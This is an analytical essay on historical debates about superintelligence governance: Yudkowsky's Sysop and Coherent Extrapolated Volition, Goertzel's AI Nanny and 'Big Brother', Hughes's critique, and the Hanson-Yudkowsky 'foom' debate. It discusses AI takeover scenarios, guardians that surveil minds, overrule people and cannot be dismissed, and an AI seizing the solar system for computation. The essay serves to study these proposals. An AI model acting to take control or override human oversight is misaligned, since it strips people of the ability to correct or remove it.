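Yudkowsky saw more promise in the "Unix Scenario" of another participant, Gordon Worley. The name comes from the Unix operating system, whose all-powerful account is called "root". In Worley's version, root would not be a conscious process, and the same protections would be part of how the world worked. Yudkowsky found this less plausible than the Sysop but psychologically better, because people who hear about a mind in charge expect it to boss them around. He argued that a superintelligence's motives could be as solid a safeguard as a law of physics, and asked what difference it would make which of the two stopped a murder.

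His question suggests a way to sort the objections. If an objection disappears when the enforcer is imagined as an unconscious mechanism, it depended on imagining a ruler, which words such as "despot" and "overlord" encourage.

| Objection | A mind enforces the rules | A mechanism enforces the same rules |
|---|---|---|
| It will do favours for some people | Possible | Disappears |
| It will turn against everyone | Its goals might change | It might malfunction |
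| The rules may be wrong | It might notice and correct them | It cannot notice |
| It must watch everything | Yes | Yes, if the rules depend on consent |
| Nobody can leave | True | True |

Only the first objection disappears completely. The third becomes more serious, because a mechanism cannot detect its makers' mistakes. The fourth still applies because consent is not a physical property like mass. A world that blocks a punch but allows a boxing match has to determine what both people want, even if it does so without consciousness.

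On 6 December, about six minutes before he forwarded this discussion to the Extropians, Yudkowsky had written, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He was replying to Robert Bradbury, who had refused to call himself a "singularitarian" and had contrasted a future in which everyone develops freely with one that depends on whether an "overlord" is willing to grant favours. Yudkowsky answered in capital letters that the Sysop Scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI. He said it was one possible outcome, to which he had given an unfortunate name, and complained that a substantial minority of people, including "Extropian Elders", could not help seeing the Sysop as an extreme kind of tribal chief.

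Yudkowsky had a good answer to Bradbury. Saying that changes depend on an overlord's favour assumes that the overlord might refuse, but the Sysop Yudkowsky described would always agree to anything that hurt nobody else. The theory of a tribal instinct did not explain away Sandberg's point about information or den Otter's about hidden flaws, because neither assumed a chief who enjoyed giving orders. Yudkowsky also had the most reason to believe that his critics had misunderstood him.

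### The despot returns

Changing the name did not end the objections. The following May, Yudkowsky wrote about an "intelligent substrate", a mind that formed part of the ground people stood on, but the arrangement was much the same. Eugen Leitl, another subscriber, still used "despot" and described the people under it as "serfs". He also complained that "Friendly AI" and "the Sysop Scenario" were jargon that nobody else used.

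Leitl estimated that the despot's wardens would use up around 90 per cent of all resources. He assumed that an advanced civilisation would use every atom and joule it had. In his view, the despot would need a warden for each person, cleverer than that person, and the wardens would have to work about a million times faster than present-day systems, communicate across great distances and predict the long-term consequences of everyone's actions.

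Yudkowsky replied that the word "despot" was a strong sign of a straw man, since the arrangement was meant to leave people with *fewer* constraints. Without protection, everyone would have to grab matter as fast as possible and constantly stay on the defensive. He also thought the wardens would have less to do, because harming someone would usually require interfering with their property, which is easier to detect than the distant effects of an action. This makes enforcement easier, but it again raises the question of who decides what belongs to whom, which Bostrom's theft-proof singleton had also left open.

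Yudkowsky replied that even if Leitl was right about the 90 per cent overhead, citizens would have 10^51 bytes of computer memory instead of 10^52, which he thought would feel more like a 2 per cent loss. He was apparently comparing the exponents, since 51 is about 2 per cent less than 52. This comparison makes sense for one person whose life improves only slightly each time their resources multiply by ten. But if the civilisation would have used the extra memory to support more people, the overhead would leave room for only a tenth as many.

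Leitl and Yudkowsky did agree about one form of control. Leitl had described a "soft" version in which the despot would alter people's minds so that they never wanted to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky called this pure evil and unnecessary, because his Sysop would stop people from hurting others without changing what they wanted.

In June Leitl objected that, whatever the nature of the deity, "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil". He argued that human morality is a rough consensus that adapts over time, and that perfect enforcement would freeze it. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would learn how people improve their moral views, so it would not be stuck with the views they held at the start.

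He also asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil. He saw no moral difference between threatening a gunman with life in prison and giving him an API error, except that the error worked better and involved no retribution. He pointed out that modern societies already try to abolish slavery by law, and asked why it would be worse to make it impossible.

This is a strong reply for murder and slavery, since hardly anyone would insist on preserving the opportunity to kill or enslave people. It is weaker for unjust rules. In the 1850s, United States federal law required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and many of them stayed free only because others broke that law. A system that perfectly enforced the property rights of the time would have stopped every escape. Imperfect enforcement lets people disobey an unjust rule and show others that it is unjust. Physical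 laws are different because nobody chose them, so they cannot be unjust in this sense. Yudkowsky's answer was that a Friendly AI would recognise the injustice too. If it did, it would be better than the law of the 1850s, but the people trying to escape would have to rely on its judgement.

Yudkowsky asked Leitl several times for a specific alternative scenario, and Leitl replied that he did not have one and simply opposed any sudden Singularity while people were still vulnerable. Yudkowsky wrote that he should never have raised the subject of the Sysop if it was going to prevent people from understanding Friendly AI. He said that he had already stopped talking about it and that what remained was "just inertia from earlier online writings".

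## Did later proposals escape the charge of dictatorship?

Yudkowsky had stopped promoting the Sysop by 2002, but he still had to explain what a superintelligence should do with its power and who would decide. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would decide if people knew more and thought better, and then act on that. He first called the idea "collective volition", and it later became known as CEV.

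Near the start he put a "misleading terminology alert", explaining that he still called the system an artificial intelligence although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. In 2001 he had complained that people who heard about a mind in charge pictured a tribal chief, and it is harder to picture a process that way. He did not mean a weaker system by the new phrase, and wrote that it "could tear apart a god like tinfoil".

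### Fred and the two boxes

In an example of Yudkowsky's, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". Somebody who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake. Yudkowsky listed these options without ranking them, but they leave Fred very different amounts of control. For example, he still chooses if someone tells him the truth, but his choice no longer matters if someone secretly moves the diamond.

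In ordinary English, people who act of their own volition choose freely. Yudkowsky kept that pleasant association but applied the word to something that can overrule a person's choice, so his usage is a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense. He was open about this and warned that the label proved nothing, since a programmer could give the same name to a process that imagined Fred as a potted plant and interpreted his waving leaves. Someone who had heard only that an AI would follow "humanity's volition" might still expect it to do what people asked.

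A harder question is what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would think the AI's code should be. The AI would have to model his mind and predict what he would decide if he knew more facts, had more time and ability to think, and were more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says this is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which Fred himself does not accept as a reason to kill. The AI would detect this and leave the murder out of his volition. Finally, it would predict how people would influence one another as they grew up together, because nobody forms their views alone.

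Yudkowsky named three things that make such predictions less reliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to today's Fred. At a short distance he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

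The AI would then look for "coherence", meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition. It would consider how strong and clear a wish was as well as how many people shared it, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled preference of 60 per cent.

The proposal would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagined an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand. That would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. The difference makes sense because wrongly preventing something usually does less harm than wrongly bringing it about. Of a thousand possible futures, ruling out one leaves 999, while steering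 humanity into one rules out the other 999.

This was a real restraint on the AI's power, but Yudkowsky changed his mind within two days of writing it. He decided the rules about coherence might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt, so the starting design might not include them. He left both the rules and his change of mind in the published text.

### Who would be in charge?

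Yudkowsky described CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for asking humanity what it wanted in its place. The answer could be another AI, a legislature, a constitution or nothing at all. On SL4 that June, Yudkowsky (2004, *Collective Volition*) added that the system would ask what humanity would *decide*, which is broader than what it would *want*. He said the AI would not be an outside servant trying to satisfy people. If it worked correctly, it would carry out humanity's own decision, so nobody would be ruling anybody. If it mispredicted that decision, though, people would be living under a very powerful machine that carried out its own decisions as if they were theirs.

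Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more say than anyone else. He accepted that their choices would still have huge effects, and wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". To choose fairly, he argued, they should follow the advice they would give to an enemy in their position. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers, skilled enough to build a working AI and humble enough to fear their own mistakes, asking what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was building one. The American would ignore advice to implement the Qur'an, so they would need advice he could accept. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world.

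The argument gives a good reason to include everyone if somebody is going to build such a machine. But the most natural advice to an enemy who is building a superintelligence is to stop. Yudkowsky believed that somebody else would then build a worse one, an empirical claim that a test of fairness cannot settle.

He also hoped to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the design. In 2003 he had told Hibbard there was nothing to fight over. A year later he asked whether several careful, well-meaning projects might disagree about the starting point, and answered, "I honestly don't know." He thought they could agree not to care as long as they were unsure. He still considered the question a distraction, because he expected well-intentioned researchers with venture capital to destroy the world by accident before any terrorists could.

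### A cruel majority

Yudkowsky admitted that CEV might let most of humanity mistreat the rest. If 80 per cent of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, and he called this "a real possibility". *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a later critique, analyses such designs using voting theory. Under the Condorcet criterion, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote must win. If 80 per cent of people share a first choice, it wins every such vote by four to one, however badly it treats everyone else. Giving more weight to strong feelings could protect the minority, but Yudkowsky had made that rule optional.

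In a published exchange with Yudkowsky, Christian Rovner described himself as a libertarian and was uncomfortable that CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky refused to add a Bill of Rights because he thought the programmers would be "taking over the world" if they fixed the outcome. He guessed that humanity would choose to have one, and said that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

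On the Extropians list, people had used "taking over" to mean gaining control of everyone else. Yudkowsky now applied it to programmers who tried to guarantee people's freedom, but not to programmers who launched a superintelligence that could overrule them. He had a point, since anyone who writes permanent rights for all of humanity exercises great power. But rights need not be permanent, and in 1998 Bostrom had suggested a clause that would let people change the rules by democratic decision.

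Yudkowsky's main safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, though he was not sure the finished theory would need one. The programmers could also switch the AI off before the final launch, but not steer it. If the first design failed, he would allow them about three tries, which he calculated as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). This figure counts only the programmers' options, and even a one-bit choice could decide what happened to everyone.

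A Last Judge might also reject a good future. Yudkowsky pointed out that the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800, including some abolitionists, who would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He was sure that something about a much better future would horrify people today.

### The fee, and Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky expected people to enjoy arguing about what humanity's volition would turn out to be, and thought this would distract them from the technical work. He therefore announced an experiment on SL4 in which anyone who wanted to discuss CEV's output had to donate to the Singularity Institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Earlier donations counted. People could still report problems and discuss technical matters for free, but he promised to bill anyone who passed off speculation as a problem.

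He was right that people on a list could waste years arguing over whether humanity's volition would favour Democrats or Republicans. But people reasonably ask who would gain and lose under any new constitution. The policy required critics who wanted to discuss the question at length to give money to the organisation they were criticising.

In December 2005 Hibbard returned to his 2003 objection that politics before the Singularity would decide whose values an AI served. He read the al-Qaeda passage as a recommendation to ignore politics because good and evil designers were equally likely to fail. He inferred that the only path left was for the institute to build AI before anyone else, which he found hard to imagine when its competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. If the institute did come first, he expected the government to take over the project and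 threaten the staff with prison. He again pointed to cryptography, where he said this had happened to George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

Hibbard also questioned Yudkowsky's plan for failing safely, in which the AI would shut down if humanity's wishes did not cohere. He asked how a shutdown would stop others from building a superintelligence by a different method, and he thought that advice to stay out of politics would make it harder to do anything about those other projects.

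Hibbard's complaint that CEV aimed at a "final" state was less fair. Yudkowsky expected humanity to replace the starting procedure and thought CEV would gradually turn into direct voting as people became wise enough. But the extrapolation would determine when people were wise enough for their votes to count. Hibbard preferred a continuing interaction between the AI and humanity.

### Buddha and Big Brother

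Three months before CEV, Goertzel (2004) had used much blunter names in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He saw two strong options, which he called "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". Big Brother was an "AI dictator" that would keep the peace and stop people from creating dangerous technologies. Buddha would be free to improve itself without limit, guided by a principle of maximising happiness, growth and choice.

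Goertzel called the pair of names a tongue-in-cheek slogan, and suggested that "Singularity Steward" might be a more useful name for Big Brother. In 2001, Broderick had considered "Steward" the least offensive replacement for "Sysop". Goertzel said that his steward would need to control only actions that threatened humanity's existence, not thoughts, as in George Orwell's *1984*. Yet he then imagined it scanning brains around the world to prevent thoughts about self-modifying AI, and in extreme cases altering the brains of rebellious researchers, which made "Big Brother" the more accurate name for that version.

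"Buddha" was more misleading, because it suggested a gentle being when Goertzel considered this option the riskier one. The AI would respect choice only as one of three values, along with happiness and growth. When two beings wanted incompatible things, it would side with the one whose choice produced more of the other two, so a human might often lose to a machine that could grow faster and enjoy more. Big Brother would at least have the job of keeping people alive and much as they were. Goertzel still tentatively preferred Buddha.

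Goertzel also doubted that an AI should start from what people wish they were, an ideal that Yudkowsky called "humaneness". Most people consider belief in God a good part of human nature, so an AI built on humaneness might adopt it, and Goertzel thought that would be a mistake. He argued that asking what wiser people would wish requires a separate standard of wisdom. CEV is meant to take that standard from each person's own idea of what knowing more and thinking better would mean.

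Goertzel was more direct than Yudkowsky about consent. He doubted that anyone could guarantee that people could keep living as they do now, and he saw three ways to proceed: lie about this, persuade people to accept the risk, or go ahead against most people's will. He chose persuasion. He was unsure about Hibbard's democratic process, but he did not want one person or a tiny research team to decide.

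### The nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) returned to the idea of a guardian with limited powers. The nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and blocking technologies that could stop it from doing its job. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly becoming more intelligent, and it would have to give up control within 200 years.

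Goertzel chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. It made the arrangement sound temporary and kind, although it also compared adults to children. But people could not dismiss this nanny, just as they could not dismiss Yudkowsky's "Transition Guide". Goertzel admitted that if people found a fatal flaw soon after launch, they could not undo the mistake. The nanny was instructed to cede control to "a more intelligent AI", not to the people it had looked after. If the hard problems were still unsolved after 200 years, people might launch it again. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the journal version, also includes a nanny that prevents the Singularity "eternally".

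Goertzel agreed that the plan was "odious", whereas Yudkowsky in 2001 had complained that his critics had misunderstood. Goertzel compared the plan to government, which he considered odious but necessary, and asked for a realistic alternative that was less odious. This shifted the argument from whether the word was fair to whether there was a better option. One reader of the article still objected that dreams of "superhuman patriarchs" made existing oppression look legitimate, while another thought that an AI nanny was the only hope.

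The modest name may also have made the job sound easier than it was. Goertzel thought a nanny would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI because it would not keep rewriting itself. But its designers would still have to choose the right goals before fixing them for 200 years. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed with Goertzel and suggested that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.

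| Proposal | Can people dismiss it once it is running? | When does its control end? | How much do people's present wishes count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Buddha | No | No set date | It weighs choice against happiness and growth |
| AI Big Brother | No | No set date | It needs the consent of a vast majority before moving towards a posthuman future |
| CEV | Only if their extrapolated selves would | When humanity's extrapolated decision replaces it | Somewhat, and more as people grow wiser |
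| AI Nanny | No | Within 200 years, unless people renew it | It avoids actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them |

All four proposals are dictatorships if a dictator is a ruler whom people cannot remove by saying they want to. They differ in how long the rule would last and how much the ruler would have to listen to the people.

### Enlightened despots

In *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), the sociologist James Hughes placed the charge of dictatorship in historical context. He wanted his fellow transhumanists to work through liberal democracy. He argued that many Enlightenment thinkers had put their hopes in modernising monarchs such as Frederick II of Prussia and Catherine the Great, because winning over one ruler seemed easier than converting the masses. On this view, such rulers were legitimate because they understood the people's interests better than the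 people did.

Hughes found the same reasoning in the novelist H. G. Wells, whose *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) imagines a benevolent "Dictatorship of the Air" that governs the world for a hundred years, until people overthrow it and the state withers away. He also found this reasoning in Yudkowsky's preference for raising a hundred million dollars over building a political movement. He treated Bostrom more gently, because Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic republic. Hughes compared CEV to the Marxist-Leninist claim that the Party expresses the true will of people who do not yet know their own interests.

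Hughes quoted Yudkowsky's remark about "the silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition" as evidence that Yudkowsky dismissed dissent. The quotation is accurate, but Yudkowsky went on to say that a CEV would have no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. He wanted people to go on thinking for themselves. Hughes left out these statements, which make CEV look much less like a Party that demands belief.

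The comparison is stronger when it comes to power. Yudkowsky wrote that when Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He exempted the AI because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere with them for their own good. A superintelligence might be better in both respects, but Fred could no more check its claim than a subject of Frederick II could check the king's.

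Hughes supported his worry about transhumanists with surveys of the World Transhumanist Association's members in 2005 and 2007. A third of respondents would not affirm that multi-party democracies with civil liberties were "the best of the existing political orders", even though the question allowed that people might devise better ones later.

That does not mean a third wanted a dictator. Hughes's examples of members who looked beyond democracy were libertarians such as More and the investor Peter Thiel, and he said neither had ever supported enlightened despotism. The question did not mention AI. The respondents were also an unusual group. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds 2008), a critical account of the 2007 survey, reports that 90 per cent were men. The idea of a Singularity also did not appeal mainly to opponents of equality. In a survey discussed in IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism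 and Singularitarianism*, 58 per cent of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45 per cent of everybody else.

Hughes thought that better-informed and cognitively enhanced citizens could strengthen democracy. He had also offered a practical alternative in a 2007 talk, whose abstract IEET published. He wanted governments and security firms to build on the networks that respond to computer viruses and develop detectors and countermeasures for dangerous machine minds. This work could start before anyone had solved Friendliness, but it would probably be too slow for a hard takeoff.

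### Does power corrupt machines?

Hughes quoted a defence of CEV that Michael Anissimov had written for the Singularity Institute in 2007. Like Yudkowsky in his defence of the Sysop, Anissimov argued that power corrupts humans for evolutionary reasons. Our ancestors did well if they used a high position to reward allies and punish enemies, so people tend to do this without thinking about it. He argued that an AI "constructed entirely without selfish motivations" could be immune. Goertzel later defended his AI nanny in the same way, saying that "power corrupts" was a fact about human psychology.

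This is a good answer to the assumption that every powerful mind must turn into a Stalin, but an AI does not have to be selfish to seize power. The machine in Yudkowsky's Riemann hypothesis example has no allies to reward or enemies to punish, yet it takes the whole solar system for computing power. When critics raised this kind of problem with the nanny, Goertzel replied that it applied mainly to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, but Yudkowsky's machine has a reason to take the solar system even without rivals.

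Anissimov also claimed only that AIs *can* be built without selfish motives. Humans would have to build them, and his theory predicts that power will tempt the builders as it tempts everyone else. Even well-meaning builders could be tempted. *Managing risks while trying to do good*, a later essay, points out that sincere altruists also want status, and often receive it for good intentions before anyone has seen the results. If the builders give an AI unfair goals, its incorruptibility makes matters worse because it will pursue those goals faithfully, whereas human despots die, quarrel with their heirs and lose interest.

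There was another objection to despots besides corruption. Sandberg had argued in 2001 that even a well-meaning despot could not gather enough information to rule a complex society. Anissimov added that large differences in power would be hard to avoid in the long run, since technology would produce many kinds of beings with different abilities. That may be true, but a world with many kinds of powerful beings does not need a single ruler.

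*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a post from 2026, also starts from the idea that circumstances corrupt people, but applies CEV to a single dictator. It argues that autocrats commit many of their worst acts to stay in power, and that Putin would probably want a world full of happy people if he were secure, better informed and wiser. The post still favours including many people's values and warns against rewarding whoever races fastest, but it argues that almost any human winner would be better than a future without human values. A commenter replied that some people enjoy having power over others for its own sake and might still want it after any amount of reflection.

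In 2004 Yudkowsky included everyone so that nobody would have a reason to fight over the AI. The post is about what would happen if one man won that fight. Even if its guess about a wiser Putin is right, the actual Putin would control the AI, and he could give it orders without first asking what a wiser version of himself would want.

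## Did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about the future or about words?

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias for about five weeks over whether a single AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Each also complained about the other's wording, and occasionally one of them changed a word, which let readers see what they still disagreed about.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a selection of the comments. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the question again on stage in June 2011. LessWrong Wiki's index to the exchange, also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, lists further rounds in 2014 and 2017. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the debate's standing among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates or the Scopes Trial.

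### Under 1 per cent and over 10

On 18 November Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful" suddenly and without warning. Hanson put this chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

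Yudkowsky argued that evolution had designed the human brain badly, that neurons were far slower than transistors, and that an AI able to redesign itself could use each improvement to find the next. Hanson thought that a capable mind needed a huge amount of accumulated content, which developers would share and trade, so no project would get far ahead. He calculated that 20 insights, each doubling an AI's power, would multiply it by about a million (2^20), which he thought was nowhere near enough.

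His test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned to use computer tools to build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team never came close to displacing anyone. Yudkowsky was amazed that anyone would compare the computer mouse to an AI that improves itself.

The two estimates may have been for slightly different events. Hanson usually described a leap that took a week or a few weeks, whereas Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if it took two years. Allowing more time makes the leap more likely, so this could explain part of the gap between their estimates, but probably not most of it. Hanson doubted that one project could leave all the others behind even if AI as a whole advanced very quickly.

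### "Unfriendly" and "a week"

Hanson and Yudkowsky settled one dispute about a word within a few comments. Hanson had listed conditions that help the winner of a technological race get far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or rivals who cannot learn from each other. He called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky, who used "unFriendly" to describe an AI's goals and behaviour, objected. He argued that a mind could be stronger than all others and still be Friendly, provided it did not kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every item on the list and suggested several more.

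In December Hanson put the distinction better. He used "project friendliness" for how the winners of a race would treat the losers, and "product friendliness" for whether the AIs would cooperate with their makers. When he asked which was the main concern, Yudkowsky chose product friendliness without hesitation. These terms would have helped Hibbard in 2003, when he worried about AIs that faithfully served a rich owner. To address the dangers of a race, Hanson suggested that rival projects buy shares in one another. He took the idea from the board game Imperial, in which the players are bankers who can buy control of a hostile country instead of fighting it.

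Yudkowsky also objected to the word "week". Hanson had summarised him as expecting an AI to go from weak to dominant "within a few weeks", and Yudkowsky replied that a week sounded short only to humans. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week. He thought the claim might have sounded less shocking if Hanson had said that 10^15 sequential operations might be enough.

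Both descriptions are accurate, but "week" was the better unit for their disagreement. Hanson mainly objected to the forecast that the leap would be over before other teams could react, and the time people need to react doesn't depend on how many operations a computer performs.

### The first world takeover

On 19 November Yudkowsky published "The First World Takeover", a post about the origin of life. For billions of years, he wrote, things had formed by accident and nothing had built on earlier successes. Then a molecule began to copy itself, and a few of the copying errors were improvements. All life on Earth descends from that molecule. He jokingly asked why all the other molecules "didn't get an equal vote", because he wanted a precedent for one small thing deciding the future of everything else.

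Hanson accepted the history. Yudkowsky said he had expected a disagreement about interpretation or emphasis. Hanson answered that after 21 years of marriage he knew better than to pick fights about tone when there were clearer points to argue about.

On the Extropians list, a takeover had usually been something that one party did to others. Yudkowsky's title made a takeover sound like a natural event that had happened before, since nobody planned the origin of life and it needed nobody's consent. Hanson had also used the phrase more mildly when he began the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which planned to "take over the world" in the sense of having costs so low that it could dominate most industries.

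Yudkowsky noticed the same kind of persuasion in Hanson's vocabulary. Hanson used "singularity" for the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He predicted another transition from the pattern, after which the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. Yudkowsky complained that using one word for all of these and for self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He had a point, because farming spread among many peoples without giving anyone control of the world. But his own use of "takeover" for both a molecule and an AI had the opposite bias.

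Renaming the events would not have settled the disagreement. Someone who called them "transitions A to D" would still have to decide whether AI was more like farming or the first living thing, and that choice largely determines the forecast.

### "Total war"

The argument was angriest at the end of November, when Yudkowsky replied in "Singletons Rule OK" to Hanson's warning against treating new technologies as total wars. Yudkowsky preferred the term "winner-take-all", which he defined as a technology that tends to give one party the *option* of becoming a singleton. Bostrom had defined "singleton" broadly enough to include a world republic. Yudkowsky said that "winner-take-all" described a property of the technology and implied nothing about whether that party would use the option, or hurt anyone if it did.

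In the comments, Hanson said he had been expressing "mild horror at encouraging total war" and had wrongly expected others to share it. Yudkowsky answered, "I did not say anything about total war, you did." The book omits both remarks.

Yudkowsky explained himself with a story in which a libertarian overhears some socialist friends talking and says he is shocked that they want babies to starve. He asks whether even discussing starvation might make it more likely. The socialists reply that only he has mentioned starving babies. The libertarian believes that socialism leads to starvation, and he may be right, but the socialists don't believe that, so he is wrong to accuse them of wanting babies to starve. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had given Hanson the sympathetic role. He wanted the two of them to compare their beliefs about what a sudden lead would cause before arguing about whether anyone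 was encouraging a war.

The story is a good answer to the charge of encouraging war, but it leaves out part of what worried Hanson. A war can start because people think somebody is about to attack them, whereas babies do not starve because a libertarian thinks they will. Hanson made this clearer in his next comment, where he wrote that if someone told the world they were building an AI that would take it over, this would sound to him like a declaration of total war.

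Yudkowsky checked the description against Hanson's own definition of total war, in which people think that the other side wants total victory, that one side can gain only what the other loses, and that they can allow little dissent or luxury. He said that he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket, that he favoured both dissent and luxury, and that his project had "yet to stab a single person in the throat". He objected to the description because he thought it was false, not because it was impolite.

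By that definition Yudkowsky was right. Hanson replied that he was not very interested in which English words fitted best, and gave the example of a human about to step on an ant. The human may not be trying very hard, but an ant that understood what was happening might see it as total war. If the human shows what he intends and has badly underestimated the ant, he could get hurt. Hanson concluded that if AIs could not take over easily, projects that announced such a plan might needlessly cause "serious and harmful conflict".

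The two probabilities affect how much this matters. Suppose that openly pursuing such a plan does good *G* if a sudden lead is possible, and harm *H*, by provoking a conflict, if it is not. If the probability that the lead is possible is *p*, the plan is worthwhile when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. The good has to be more than 9 times the harm if *p* is 10 per cent, and more than 99 times the harm if *p* is 1 per cent. Hanson therefore had far more reason than Yudkowsky to worry about how the plan sounded, even if they cared equally about peace.

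Hanson himself qualified this worry a week later, when he wrote that "most who thought you could succeed" would see the plan as an act of war. Hardly anyone believed the small institute could succeed, so its plan was unlikely to start a war.

### A god, a love and George Washington

On 9 December Hanson tried to describe the deeper disagreement in "Two Visions of Heritage". In his own vision, people inherit innovations accumulated through competition, and their descendants will keep adding more while their values change. In the vision he attributed to Yudkowsky, a team of geniuses creates an AI that loves what they tell it to love. The AI wipes away most of the past more thoroughly than the biblical flood and becomes "a God to rule us all". Hanson called his own account dry and the other "a grand inspiring saga".

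Yudkowsky said this did not represent his views "even poorly". Two days later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) set out his positions without defending them. He repeated that programmers should not give an AI their personal values, and referred readers to CEV, in which humanity's extrapolated wishes would decide. He personally hoped for a superintelligence that would set up better rules, fade into the background and finally disappear when people no longer needed it. He thought anyone who called this a god should also say that a malevolent god rules us now, since people age and die.

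Hanson replied that a plan to follow everybody's wishes was still Yudkowsky's plan. He compared it to love. A man can love Suzy, or kind and funny women in general, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects. "But even very meta loves are loves," he wrote. He allowed that Yudkowsky's plan might be superior, but said many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world "as an act of war against them".

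Yudkowsky objected to "love" because it suggested that he was imposing a personal taste. He argued that someone who divides a pie into three equal shares is not morally equivalent to someone who takes the whole pie, even though both are doing what they want. He wrote that, by Hanson's reasoning, George Washington was "just a tyrant who wanted democracy".

This is a good reply to the claim that every choice about other people is equally a form of control, but it doesn't deal with how other people would react. Washington had to fight a long war against people who disputed his right to change their government. One commenter also pointed out that Washington, as president, put down the Whiskey Rebellion, in which farmers resisted a federal tax. And everyone could see Washington leave office, whereas outsiders would have had no such evidence about an AI before its launch.

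In the same comment thread, Hanson suggested that if a takeoff lasted two years and others noticed the AI after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping the project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Another commenter asked what would happen if an insider threatened to go public unless the programmers changed the AI's instructions. Secrecy would protect the project from thieves, but it would also make a generous plan look more hostile to anyone who found out about it.

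### Whose ring?

On 15 December Yudkowsky published "Not Taking Over the World". He asked Hanson to imagine that somebody had given him unlimited power, and to say what he would do with it "so as to not take over the world". If Hanson did nothing, sick people he could have saved would die. Hanson could not claim that he had to crush his enemies or keep watch on everyone, because with unlimited power he would not have to do anything. Yudkowsky admitted that saying a person who did nothing had taken over the world would stretch the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

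Hanson answered with a different scene, in which a dozen people stand around a pedestal holding a magic ring that makes its owner all-powerful. He said he would grab the ring first if he thought the group could not reach a deal, somebody else was about to grab it, and he would use it better. He accepted that others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it.

Yudkowsky complained that he had asked what Hanson would *do* with the ring, not whether he would take it. Yudkowsky thought the moral question was how someone uses power, while Hanson kept returning to how they get it. "Taking over the world" covers both getting power and using it, so each could feel that the other was avoiding the question.

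When Yudkowsky pressed him, Hanson said he would think very carefully and make no sudden moves. He added that he had not meant to criticise Yudkowsky's plans for the ring and was glad somebody was working on them. His objection was that people who overestimated the danger would neglect other important problems.

### The argument in neutral terms

If Hanson and Yudkowsky had agreed to drop "takeover", "total war", "god" and "Friendly", they could have described the plan as one in which a group builds an AI that can overrule everyone, tells it to do what humanity would want on reflection, and does not ask everyone's permission first. Three questions would remain, some harder than others.

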